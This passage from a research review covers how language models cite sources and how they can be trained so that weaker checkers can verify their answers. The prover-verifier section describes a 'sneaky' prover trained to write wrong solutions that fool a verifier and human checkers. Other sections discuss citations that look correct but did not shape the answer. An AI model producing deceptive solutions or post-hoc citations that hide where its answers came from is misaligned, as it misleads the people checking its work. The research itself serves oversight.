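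The best support for their account comes from the 16–31 band. Models could cite a single 16-sentence passage there, and the scoring favored that most, but three of the four did better with several shorter passages. Llama-70B scored 0.68 with four-sentence passages and 0.66 with one of 16, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.77 with eight-sentence passages and 0.76 with one of 16. Both models also had higher recall at their best setting than at *k* = 2, which the precision rule can't explain. For these models, very short passages seem to have made it harder to cite enough evidence. But the *k* = 2 baseline is demanding, since citing 16 sentences means listing at least eight separate passages for one statement.

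Checks on the automatic judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, don't remove the problem with precision. The researchers scored 200 statements with the model, dataset and passage size hidden, although they could see how long the passages were. Their F1 scores matched the judge's exactly in 81% of cases. On 600 statements, the judge's scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92. Llama-3.3-70B rescored 35,926 statements, and its scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.88 for every passage size.

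The judge's agreement with the human scores was somewhat weaker for long passages. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.78 for passages of one or two sentences and 0.64 for those of 16 or 32. Overall, the judge seems to apply the scoring rule reliably. But the people used the same rule, so their agreement with the judge can't show that the rule is fair to both short and long passages.

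### Different statements in the same band

Sorting by volume creates another difficulty, because passage size affects the volume. For example, one sentence in a report may confirm a simple statement about an agency's budget. At *k* = 1, the model cites that sentence, and the statement drops out of the analysis because its volume is 1. At *k* = 8, the model cites the one passage containing the sentence, and the statement falls in the 8–15 band.

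For each statement in this band from the *k* = 1 runs, the model collected at least eight separate sentences, perhaps because the claim was complicated or because the model couldn't find good support. Comparisons within the band may therefore match easy claims at *k* = 8 with hard ones at *k* = 1, which would make longer passages look better than they are.

The sample sizes suggest that this matters. In the 8–15 band, Llama-70B produced 339 statements at *k* = 1 and 1,077 at *k* = 8. In the 16–31 band, it produced 225 at *k* = 2 and 1,141 at *k* = 8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but argue that they measure how good a citation is when it occurs, not how often it occurs. This doesn't answer the objection, because the statements may differ in difficulty.

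Leaving out single-sentence citations also removes the case that short citations are designed for, in which one sentence is enough to support the statement. Among the remaining statements, short citation lists were still the most common. At *k* = 1, Llama-70B produced 1,253 statements that cited two or three sentences and 718 that cited four to 15. For the statements that cited two or three, moving to two-sentence passages raised Llama-70B's F1 by only 16%.

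The test that chose one setting per task avoids the sorting problem because its main comparison covers statements of every volume. The average gain was 23%, or 29% when the researchers restricted the test to volumes of 2 to 63. The 23% figure is probably the better guide to what a designer would gain on this benchmark, but it still includes the advantage from the precision rule, and the comparison no longer holds the amount of cited text constant.

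The results also come from favourable conditions for citing, since the model always received a document containing all the evidence. A search system may retrieve only part of the evidence, and passage size then also affects which text the model receives. None of the four models was a frontier model, so the size of the effect in the best current systems is unknown.

### Small passages in other experiments

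Wang and colleagues link their findings to two earlier experiments on how models read fragmented text. Both measured answers and neither measured citations.

In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) hid a passage containing the answer among roughly 20,000 tokens of related text that didn't contain it. They made a short, medium and long version of each passage. For general-knowledge questions, these were the sentence with the answer, its whole paragraph, and that paragraph with four more on either side. They tested seven models on general-knowledge, biomedical and mathematical questions, and accuracy rose with passage length for all three kinds of question.

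On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 48% of the time with the short version of the passage, 62% with the medium and 73% with the long. GPT-4o rose from 77% with the short version to 98% with the long. The models were nearly always right when they received only the short version, so it contained enough information, and their difficulty was in finding it. Gemini was also less accurate when the passage came near the end than when it came first. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 33% with the short version and from 84% to 65% with the long.

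Some of this advantage may come from repetition. The long biomedical passages included database rows that repeated the answer, and the long mathematical ones included a full solution. Bianchi and colleagues also note that they did not control the share of the input that the relevant passage took up. They removed the text around the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues left it in place. Bianchi and colleagues' result is a good reason not to give a model isolated sentences, but it doesn't show that numbering the sentences of a complete document is harmful.

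Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while keeping the total length about the same. Each question came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which were needed to answer it. The researchers removed irrelevant paragraphs in stages and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same articles, keeping the evidence in about the same position. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models scored up to 10% better with fewer, longer documents.

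Wang and colleagues see this study as a parallel to their own result, but two of its findings count against the idea that fragments generally hurt performance. The third model family, Qwen2, did about equally well at every setting. And when Levy and colleagues replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with random ones, the larger models improved as the number of documents increased. Text that resembled the evidence seems to have confused the models more than the number of documents did.

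The accuracy of automated fact-checking shows a similar rise with passage length. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a checker that compares each claim with the five best-matching passages. On a set of claims about Wikipedia, its accuracy levelled off above 13 sentences per passage, peaked at 94% with 15 and then dipped slightly. But the checker always used five passages, so it read about five sentences at the shortest setting and 75 at the most accurate one. Wang and colleagues tried to remove this difference in the amount of text.

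Short passages can work well if they include the necessary context. *Tessera* (2026) compares ordinary blocks of text with small units of evidence from web pages, to which structural information has been added. For the same amount of text, contexts that included these units gave more accurate answers in all 51 comparisons, by 1.8 to 6.7 percentage points. This fits the earlier prediction that rewriting sentences to stand alone would reduce the disadvantage of short passages, although the experiment measured the accuracy of answers, not citations.

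### Sentence numbers with ranges

No independent group appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment, and two older comparisons of citation formats suggest the opposite result. Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *CoTAR*, had GPT-4 cite at the level of copied phrases, sentences or passages. Average citation quality was 77.8 for phrases, 75.8 for sentences and 68.3 for passages. These averages combine different measures at each level, and the level also changed how the model wrote its answers, so they are only weak evidence about passage size.

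The other comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested GLM-4 with fixed blocks of 128 tokens and with numbered sentences that it could join into ranges. Sentence numbers gave the higher F1 in three of four pairings:

| How GLM-4 cited | F1 with blocks | F1 with sentence numbers | Average snippet with sentence numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| While answering, from the whole document | 51.6 | 65.4 | 169 tokens |
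| While answering, from retrieved text | 72.5 | 79.1 | 48 tokens |
| After answering, from the whole document | 47.3 | 57.3 | 147 tokens |
| After answering, from retrieved text | 63.8 | 62.8 | 48 tokens |

In the rows for the whole document, GLM-4 joined so many sentences that its snippets were longer than the blocks, so the precision rule may have favoured them. In the second row, the model read only the retrieved sentences or blocks before answering. Its correctness was 79% of its level without citations when it read sentences and 87% when it read blocks, as expected from Bianchi and colleagues' results.

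The last row is the most informative because the answers were identical in both formats and only the citations changed. Snippets of 48 tokens, about a sentence or two, scored within a point of blocks more than twice as long. In this test, the model had less text to search and didn't have to write the answer at the same time. The result covers one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that sentence-level citation need not lower attribution quality by itself.

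Long lists of separate sentences may be the larger problem. Zhang and colleagues also trained two versions of a model on the same questions and answers but with different citations. One version learned from citations to ranges of neighbouring sentences. The other learned from citations to sentences retrieved one by one, which were often scattered, such as sentences 3, 7 and 15. On LongBench-Chat, the version trained on ranges had an F1 score of 63.6, compared with 50.1 for the other. It could still cite a single sentence when one was enough.

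## Experiments that compare answering with, without and before citing

Wang and colleagues found that passage size made little difference to the correctness of answers, but every model in their experiment had to cite. Testing whether citing itself makes answers worse requires comparing the same models with and without citations. Zhang and colleagues did this for seven models on LongBench-Cite, and the average correctness of answers was lower for all seven when they had to cite.

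### The cost of citing while answering

In the condition without citations, each model received only the document and the question. In the other condition, it cited numbered sentences in the benchmark's usual format. GPT-4o graded both sets of answers on a scale up to 100.

| Model | Correctness without citing | Correctness with citing | Correctness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78.3 | 77.6 | 99% |
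| Mistral Large | 76.4 | 73.6 | 96% |
| GLM-4 | 77.2 | 73.7 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5 | 62.0 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 69.4 | 88% |
| GLM-4-9B | 70.8 | 62.3 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 52.1 | 86% |

The last column averages the ratios for five groups of tasks, so it can differ slightly from the ratio of the two scores beside it.

The loss depended heavily on the task. Across the seven models, the ratio averaged 99% on HotpotQA but 87% on GovReport, where every model did worse with citations and GPT-4o fell from 61.3 to 46.0. A HotpotQA answer is often a single fact, while a summary of a government report contains many statements that each need a citation. Citing therefore probably interferes most with long answers that condense a lot of text.

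Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the models having seen few answers in this format during the training that turned them into assistants. If they are right, more training on the format should remove the loss. But the citing condition also added sentence numbers, an example and a rule about dividing the answer, and any of these could have contributed. A third condition, with the numbers and the example but no citations, would have shown how much those two contributed.

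### Answering first and citing afterwards

A designer can avoid the loss by letting the model answer freely and adding citations later. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method they call coarse-to-fine:

1. The model reads the whole document and answers the question without citing.
2. The software uses each sentence of the answer to search the document for related blocks of 128 tokens, and keeps about 40. The model reads these together, divides the answer into statements and cites blocks for each one.
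3. The software joins each cited block to its neighbours and numbers the complete sentences. The model then picks out the ones that support the statement, as ranges such as 6 to 8, or reports that it found none.

With GLM-4, the coarse-to-fine method produced a citation F1 of 65.8 and snippets averaging 89 tokens. F1 was almost the same when GLM-4 cited while answering from the whole document, but the snippets were nearly twice as long. Adding citations with the coarse-to-fine method also didn't make the answers less correct, because GLM-4 left their wording unchanged. The method takes longer, since the model has to run several times.

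GLM-4's citations were better when it answered only from retrieved sentences, but many of those answers were poor. On GovReport, this method had the highest citation F1 of the nine that Zhang and colleagues tested (91.1) but the lowest correctness (29.0, compared with 65.9 for answers without citations). GLM-4 was summarizing a report from about 40 of its sentences. Claims drawn from so few sentences are easy to cite, but the summary probably leaves out much of the report.

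In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on the ALCE benchmark with Llama-3-8B. When the model read the five best passages in full, its average citation F1 was 35.3 and its average correctness 22.1. When it read summaries of the passages, F1 rose to 45.1 and correctness fell to 15.6. With only key snippets, F1 was 48.5 and correctness 11.6, so choosing among these designs by citation F1 would mean choosing the one with the lowest correctness.

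### Training on answers with citations

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether training could remove the drop in performance from citing in one pass. They used coarse-to-fine to make 44,600 training examples, discarding answers in which fewer than a fifth of the statements had citations. They trained LongCite-8B (from Llama-3.1-8B) and LongCite-9B (from GLM-4-9B) on these and a set of general examples. They also trained a second version of each on the same questions and answers without the citations.

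The versions that learned to cite gave more correct answers. LongCite-8B scored 71.7, compared with 67.6 for its counterpart, and LongCite-9B scored 70.4, compared with 65.6. Both scored higher than their counterparts on all five groups of tasks. The gain was largest on GovReport, where prompted models had lost the most. LongCite-9B scored 59.6 there, compared with 46.4 for its counterpart.

The researchers read some of the answers side by side and concluded that the citing models were better at finding evidence and made fewer things up. They also suggest that the model can tell from the sentence numbers in an answer which parts of the document it has already used. The versions trained without citations tended to draw on the beginning of a document and neglect the rest.

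The apparent benefit of citing depends on which models are compared. LongCite-9B only matched the standard assistant version of GLM-4-9B, which scored 70.8 without citing. Training on the uncited answers seems to have produced a rather weak model, which makes the citing version look better. LongCite-8B beat the standard Llama assistant, which scored 60.2, but so did its counterpart trained on uncited answers. The results are good evidence that training can keep citing from making answers worse, but weaker evidence that citing makes them better.

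Yu and colleagues found the opposite. They trained Llama-3-8B on SynSciQA++, a synthetic set of questions and cited answers, and compared it with a model trained on the same data without citations. The answers from the model trained with citations were less correct. They suggest that markers such as "[3]" draw the model's attention away from the content, because such markers mean little in ordinary text.

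C2-Cite changes how the model represents a citation marker. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. C2-Cite replaces the marker's embedding with the average embedding of the words in the cited document, so the marker carries some of the document's content. It also trains the model to keep attending to earlier markers as it writes. With the same training data, average citation F1 rose from 32.8 to 53.2 and correctness from 22.1 to 24.3. When the researchers removed the document content from the markers, correctness fell by 22% on average, so some of the harm from citing may come from the way models represent citations.

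F1 and correctness still conflicted on one of the three ALCE datasets, QAMPARI, which asks for lists of answers. As Yu and colleagues improved the quality of the training data, C2-Cite's F1 there rose from 18.5 to 29.6, but its correctness fell from 16.6 to 13.8.

The two studies differ in many ways that could explain their conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues added citations to finished answers, had models cite ranges of sentences in one long document, and used GPT-4o to grade correctness. Yu and colleagues had models cite separate documents and measured how much of a reference answer the model reproduced. Neither study varied these choices one at a time.

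### Comparing the two orders directly

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. These were ALCE, LongBench-Cite, REASONS (which asks for the sources of sentences in scientific papers) and FEVER (a collection of claims to verify). Seven of the eight methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B.

The most closely matched comparison of the two orders is between two methods that both retrieve evidence and otherwise use simple prompts. In this study, F1 measures how well a response's citations match a reference list. Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response, not the share of sentences that are fully supported.

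| Dataset | F1, citing during | F1, citing after | Coverage, citing during | Coverage, citing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| LongBench-Cite | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| REASONS | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FEVER | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Citing afterwards had higher coverage on all four datasets but a lower F1 on three. The coverage figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same words but reports very different values for them. For citing afterwards on ALCE, recall was 0.28 and coverage was 0.62.

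Saxena and colleagues also compared two more elaborate methods, one that cites while writing and one that cites afterwards. On FEVER, citing while writing reached an F1 of 0.94 but a coverage of only 0.27, while citing afterwards reached an F1 of 0.77 and a coverage of 0.74. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored much higher on both measures. The methods come from different research groups and differ in more than their timing, so timing may not explain these results.

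Human judges gave higher scores to responses whose citations were added afterwards. Two university library staff judged 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. They gave the top mark for "answer correctness" to 78% of the responses with later citations and 69% of the others. But a response earned this mark if the cited evidence supported every claim in it, whether or not the claims were true. The mark is therefore a strict measure of attribution quality, and a false answer such as GopherCite's about Red Bull and wings could have earned it.

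The 78% and 69% are averages over slightly different sets of methods and datasets, because some methods were not run on every dataset. The judges also found what the paper calls hallucinated citations in 37% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 41% of the others. The 78% and 37% for citing afterwards add up to 115%, so at least 15% of those responses must have received both marks. This is possible because any source outside the reference list counted as hallucinated, even if it was real and supported the claim.

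Saxena and colleagues recommend answering first and citing afterwards for high-stakes uses. Their human ratings give this some support, but don't show that the answers were correct more often.

### Exact quotations

A quotation lets readers see the evidence without opening the source, but the model has to copy it correctly. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of getting exact quotations from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In their system, FullCite, the model follows each claim with a document's identifier and a passage copied from that document.

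- **Prompting:** the model has only its instructions to go by.
- **Constrained writing:** the software allows only words that continue a passage in the source, as it did for GopherCite. If the model gets stuck, it starts again, up to three times.
- **Post-hoc alignment:** the model quotes freely, and the software replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document, if their word overlap is at least 0.7.

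Post-hoc alignment differs from the post-hoc citation in the other studies because the model has already chosen and quoted a document while answering. The software repairs that citation instead of looking for a new one.

The researchers scored the quotations by how well they matched reference passages, a measure they call snippet F1. They used ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ExpertQA (questions from specialists in 32 fields).

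| Dataset and model | Prompting | Constrained writing | Post-hoc alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Qwen | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| ASQA, Gemma | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| BioASQ, Qwen | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| BioASQ, Gemma | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| ExpertQA, Qwen | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| ExpertQA, Gemma | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Alignment did at least as well as constrained writing in every row because it tolerates small errors. In one example, the source refers to "culturally responsible" learning environments and the model wrote "culturally responsive". Alignment corrected the word, whereas constrained writing would have forced the model to start again at that point.

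The rise from 12.8 to 61.9 probably overstates what repairing quotations achieves. Between the same two settings, Qwen's score for citing the right documents rose from 33.9 to 81.0, and repairing a quotation can't change which document the model cited. Retries and refusals may account for some of that second increase. When every attempt failed, the system replied that it could not answer from the documents. This happened for 42% of ASQA questions with alignment and 57% with constrained writing, but for almost none with prompting. If the scores leave out refusals, they cover only the questions for which the system produced a quotation.

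FullCite's results also show how missing citations can distort a comparison. On BioASQ's yes/no questions, prompted models scored 81.8 for correct answers, against 69.5 with alignment and 63.9 with constrained writing. But the prompted models gave a citation for only 36% of these questions, compared with over 90% in the other two settings. Yeginbergen and colleagues treat the prompted score as inflated because the task was to give an answer with evidence.

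That is fair for a reader who needs the evidence. But the score measures only whether "yes" or "no" was right, so the drop may also mean that compulsory quotation made the answers less accurate. Refusals are too rare on BioASQ, at 5% or less, to explain the whole drop. The condition with no citations is a poor baseline for testing this. It scored 38.6, which random guessing would probably beat, so something other than the absence of citations must have lowered its score.

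The paper also tests true post-hoc citation, in which Gemma answers first and a search then finds supporting sentences. This method's snippet F1 was 75.1 on ASQA, higher than any FullCite setting, but only 16.8 on BioASQ. ASQA questions come with fewer than two documents on average and BioASQ questions with five, so the search had more chances to make mistakes on BioASQ.

### Correct answers with incomplete evidence

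Most studies of citation quality mix two kinds of failure. The first is a wrong answer, which may have no supporting source. The second is a right answer with incomplete citations, which leaves the reader to find the missing evidence or give up on a good answer. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) uses the term "citation failure" only for the second kind and introduces a benchmark, CiteControl, to measure it.

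Their example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup attempt in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If a model answers with this date and cites only the second document, the answer is correct, but a reader who doesn't know the capital can't confirm it.

CiteControl gives a model a question and about 20 documents, with a known answer and a known set of evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models and measured evidence recall, the share of the necessary documents that a model cited, on the questions it had answered correctly. When one document was enough, nearly all models with three billion parameters or more had a recall above 95%. On two datasets that usually require several documents, recall was much lower:

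| Model | MuSiQue: correct answers | MuSiQue: evidence recall | NeoQA: correct answers | NeoQA: evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 54% | 55% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 76% | 85% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 74% | 86% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 87% | 96% | 94% |

Even when GPT-5.2 answered a MuSiQue question correctly, it left out 13% of the evidence on average. Models usually cited the document that contained the words of the answer and left out the documents that led to it, such as the one about Kinshasa. Most models had less trouble with questions about the time between two events. The answer to such a question appears in neither document, so no single document looks sufficient.

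The omissions resemble the Alberic III example, in which a model cited one sentence and left out the neighbouring ones. But the passages here were whole paragraphs or articles, averaging 82 to 283 words, so short passages can't be the only reason that models cite too little. Answers that combine sources are hard to cite completely at any passage size.

Buchmann and Gurevych reduced the omissions by combining three signals after the model had answered: the probability the model gave to each citation, the similarity between the document and the text of the question and answer, and the model's attention, which is the internal weights that control how much each part of the input contributes as the model writes. Attention was most useful for finding documents that contained the answer's words. Text similarity helped to find documents for the earlier steps, partly because it took the question into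 account. Combining all three signals improved citations by at least 5% on average for each of the six models tested, without changing the answers. The researchers set the number of documents to cite for each dataset or question, but a deployed system would have to choose that number itself.

### Citations that did not produce the answer

If a model writes a statement before finding a source to cite, the citation may not show where the statement came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal influence on it. For example, a model may know from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write it, and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. This citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same as a faithful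 one.

Wallat and colleagues consider post-hoc citations unfaithful by design, because the answer exists before the search for support begins. That claim is too strong for coarse-to-fine, in which the model reads the whole document before answering. The cited sentence may well have shaped the answer, but the citing step provides no way to tell whether it did.

Citing while writing does not guarantee faithfulness either. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took a few words from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of another document and asked the question again. If the model had relied on its original source, the addition should have made no difference. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited,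 and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added the control it lacked, the same documents without the planted words. When the planted words were in documents that the answer already cited elsewhere, the model cited 79% to 90% of these documents somewhere in its new answer. It cited all of them without the planted words, so the high rate doesn't show that the words attracted citations. In the main test, which used relevant but uncited documents, the planted words attracted the citation in 14% to 15% of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third and 3% on questions about web text.

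In one case, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, Qwen cited the summary instead of the article, which was still available. They acknowledge another interpretation. The altered summary now contains some of the claim's words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result.

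Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on web text. This counts against the suggestion in *MCite-RL* that learning to answer and learning to cite overlap, although the models had learned to search for their own passages and were given fixed ones in this test.

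A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a source supports a statement, regardless of where the model got the statement. Faithfulness matters when readers take the citation as a sign that the model based its answer on the source. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents may be too complex for a simple check. Post-hoc citation can also be one-sided, because a search for passages that support a finished draft can miss one that contradicts it.

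*CAGE* (2026) instead chooses the evidence before writing the answer. The system first builds a map that links the question to documents and the documents to "answer units", each of which holds the content of a future statement but not its wording. The map fixes the citations for each unit. The model then writes from the selected documents alone, and the system declines to answer if it has selected none. The evidence is therefore much more likely to have shaped the answer. But a document that the map leaves out can't contribute to the answer, and GLM-4's summaries from retrieved sentences show how much restricting what a model reads can harm its output.

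### Wide passages for the model, short ones for the reader

Wang and colleagues found that models usually cited best with passages of four or eight sentences, but a later step can shorten the passages readers see without changing the answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. Coarse-to-fine, which extracts the supporting sentences from the cited blocks, had an average F1 two points higher than having GLM-4 cite retrieved blocks whole. F1 rose on four of the five task groups and fell by 0.4 on the other. The gain is more convincing because it came with shorter passages, while the precision rule favours long ones.

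*Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* narrows citations further, to parts of sentences. Its method takes a question, an answer and the surrounding text, and marks the fragments a reader needs. The fragments must read naturally, so highlighting "1981" alone is not acceptable when the question is when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. In 35% of the hand-labelled examples, a whole-sentence citation would have included irrelevant material.

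Labelling by hand is slow, so the researchers had other language models generate more examples, and trained a small model on the hand-labelled ones to filter out poor results. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on both the hand-labelled and the generated examples. They scored the fragments by similarity to the human labels and by GPT-4o's ratings of accuracy, conciseness and readability. These scores measure whether a fragment resembles what an annotator would choose, but not whether it saves a reader time. The method also handles only simple question-answer pairs, so a system would first have to split a long answer into separate claims, which can lose context.

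Narrowing can't supply evidence that the model never cited. Coarse-to-fine reduces this problem by joining each block to its neighbours before extracting sentences. This would recover the missing lines about Alberic III, but not the document about Kinshasa, which is a different source.

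## Experiments that train models to be easy to check

The designs in the previous section mostly change a model's instructions or add steps around it, but a developer can also train the model itself. LongCite learned by imitating well-cited answers. In reinforcement learning, a model instead writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score rewards answers that are easy to check, the result depends heavily on what else the score rewards.

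### Rewarding supported quotations

GopherCite learned from human judgments of its quotations. Menick and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on sample answers that raters had judged plausible and supported. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs of responses. They used its scores for reinforcement learning and for reranking, which means picking the highest-scoring of many candidate answers to the same question.

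The table shows the percentage of answers that raters judged both plausible and supported, for 115 short factual questions and 121 questions asking for an explanation.

| Version of GopherCite | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 answers | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 answers | 74.8 | 66.9 |

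Each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points. Both uses of the reward model helped, and on the factual questions the best version came close to the 83.5% that human-written answers and evidence received. Combining the two methods did not help on those questions. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the candidate answers more alike, which left less variety to choose from.

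As the reward model chose from more candidates, the reinforcement-learning version of GopherCite gave explanations that were supported more often but were less often plausible replies to the question, an early sign of a trade-off. Raters preferred GopherCite's best explanations to popular Reddit answers with links 42.9% of the time, counting ties as half.

The training also did not make answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. Raters judged 22.4% of GopherCite's answers truthful, compared with 31.0% for the original Gopher model, which gave no evidence. The original model was less informative, and GopherCite had been trained always to answer directly, so part of the drop probably comes from GopherCite no longer giving safe non-answers. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted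 a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Some true statements cannot be supported by a short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Confirming this would require a list of every president's occupations. Rewarding a model for quotable claims can therefore discourage such statements, even when they are useful.

### Training against a weaker checker

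In mathematics, an answer is right or wrong whatever a rater thinks of it, which makes the cost of checkability easier to measure. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model to solve grade-school word problems in steps that a much weaker model could check. They call the first model the prover and the second the verifier. Ideally, the pair would meet two conditions:

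- **Completeness:** the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it.

Neither condition holds perfectly for real models, so the training tries to get closer to both over several rounds:

1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some of them wrong.
2. The verifier learns from these to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training.
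3. The prover then trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original state. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round is less likely to work in the next.

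The exact reward matters for interpreting the results. Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. In the helpful role, the reward is:

- *V′* if the solution is correct and *V′* is above zero
- −*V′* if the solution is incorrect and *V′* is above zero
- −1 if *V′* is zero or below, whether or not the solution is correct

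A correct solution that the verifier finds slightly less convincing than average therefore loses a full point, while a wrong one that scores 0.5 above average loses only half a point. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because a rule that put correctness first trained less well. They didn't test solutions from the correctness-first rule on people.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues compared this method with training for correct answers alone. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgments on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

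Training for correctness alone gave the most accurate model and the least readable solutions. They became longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and late in training were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking less optimized ones. The decline was steepest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where readers most need to spot mistakes.

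After the helpful prover was trained against the verifier, people judged its solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. The prover also became better at mathematics, but it improved only about half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone. The 20-point difference is the legibility tax. Because the prover made about half the improvement, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

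Kirchner and colleagues say they may have overestimated the tax because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so any pressure to write readable steps also restricted its reasoning. The helpful and sneaky roles also shared one set of weights, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, possibly because the same model was learning to give wrong answers. The researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read. They knew of no principled way to choose that point, so the comparison leaves out models that might offer some of the best trade-offs between accuracy and readability.

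The results also depended on the size of the verifier. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions became accurate but hard for people to follow. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A weak model can apparently stand in for a hurried person only if its size relative to the prover is within a certain range.

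Training in the sneaky role made mistakes harder to find. In a pilot study with ten people, accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the result.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried to remove the tax by using separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions easy to check. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then froze it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a verifier could check while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which was told the right answer, tried to write convincing arguments for wrong ones.

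Kirchner and colleagues count a prover as complete only if it always solves the problem. Kim and Lee needed a different definition of checkability, which requires only that the verifier accept a solution when its answer is correct. A model can therefore be checkable and still make mistakes. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator must keep the wrong answer, but its reward falls if the result looks unusually convincing.

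The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7B, and the verifier was a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the design almost guarantees that the two middle rows are nearly equal. It is less clear whether the translations were easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They didn't test the translations on people, so they have shown how to preserve accuracy but not that human checkers benefit.

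Ordinary training may also have scored low because the prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, whereas the translator received a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge this as possibly another main cause of the tax. Letting the prover reason privately before writing the proof would test this. If the gap closed, a separate translator might be unnecessary.

Both experiments used mathematics problems without sources. The contractors could find everything they needed in the solution itself, while a person checking a citation has to read a passage and compare it with a claim. The training also needed a known answer to every problem, and a long report rarely has one. The 20-point loss in performance is therefore not an estimate of how much performance models lose when they have to cite sources.

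Separating the two jobs can also work for cited answers, as post-hoc citation already shows. Kim and Lee's translator goes further because it can rewrite the explanation, perhaps splitting a combined claim into steps with one source each. But a translator for cited answers would have to preserve every claim, which is much harder than copying one number.

### Rewarding citations directly

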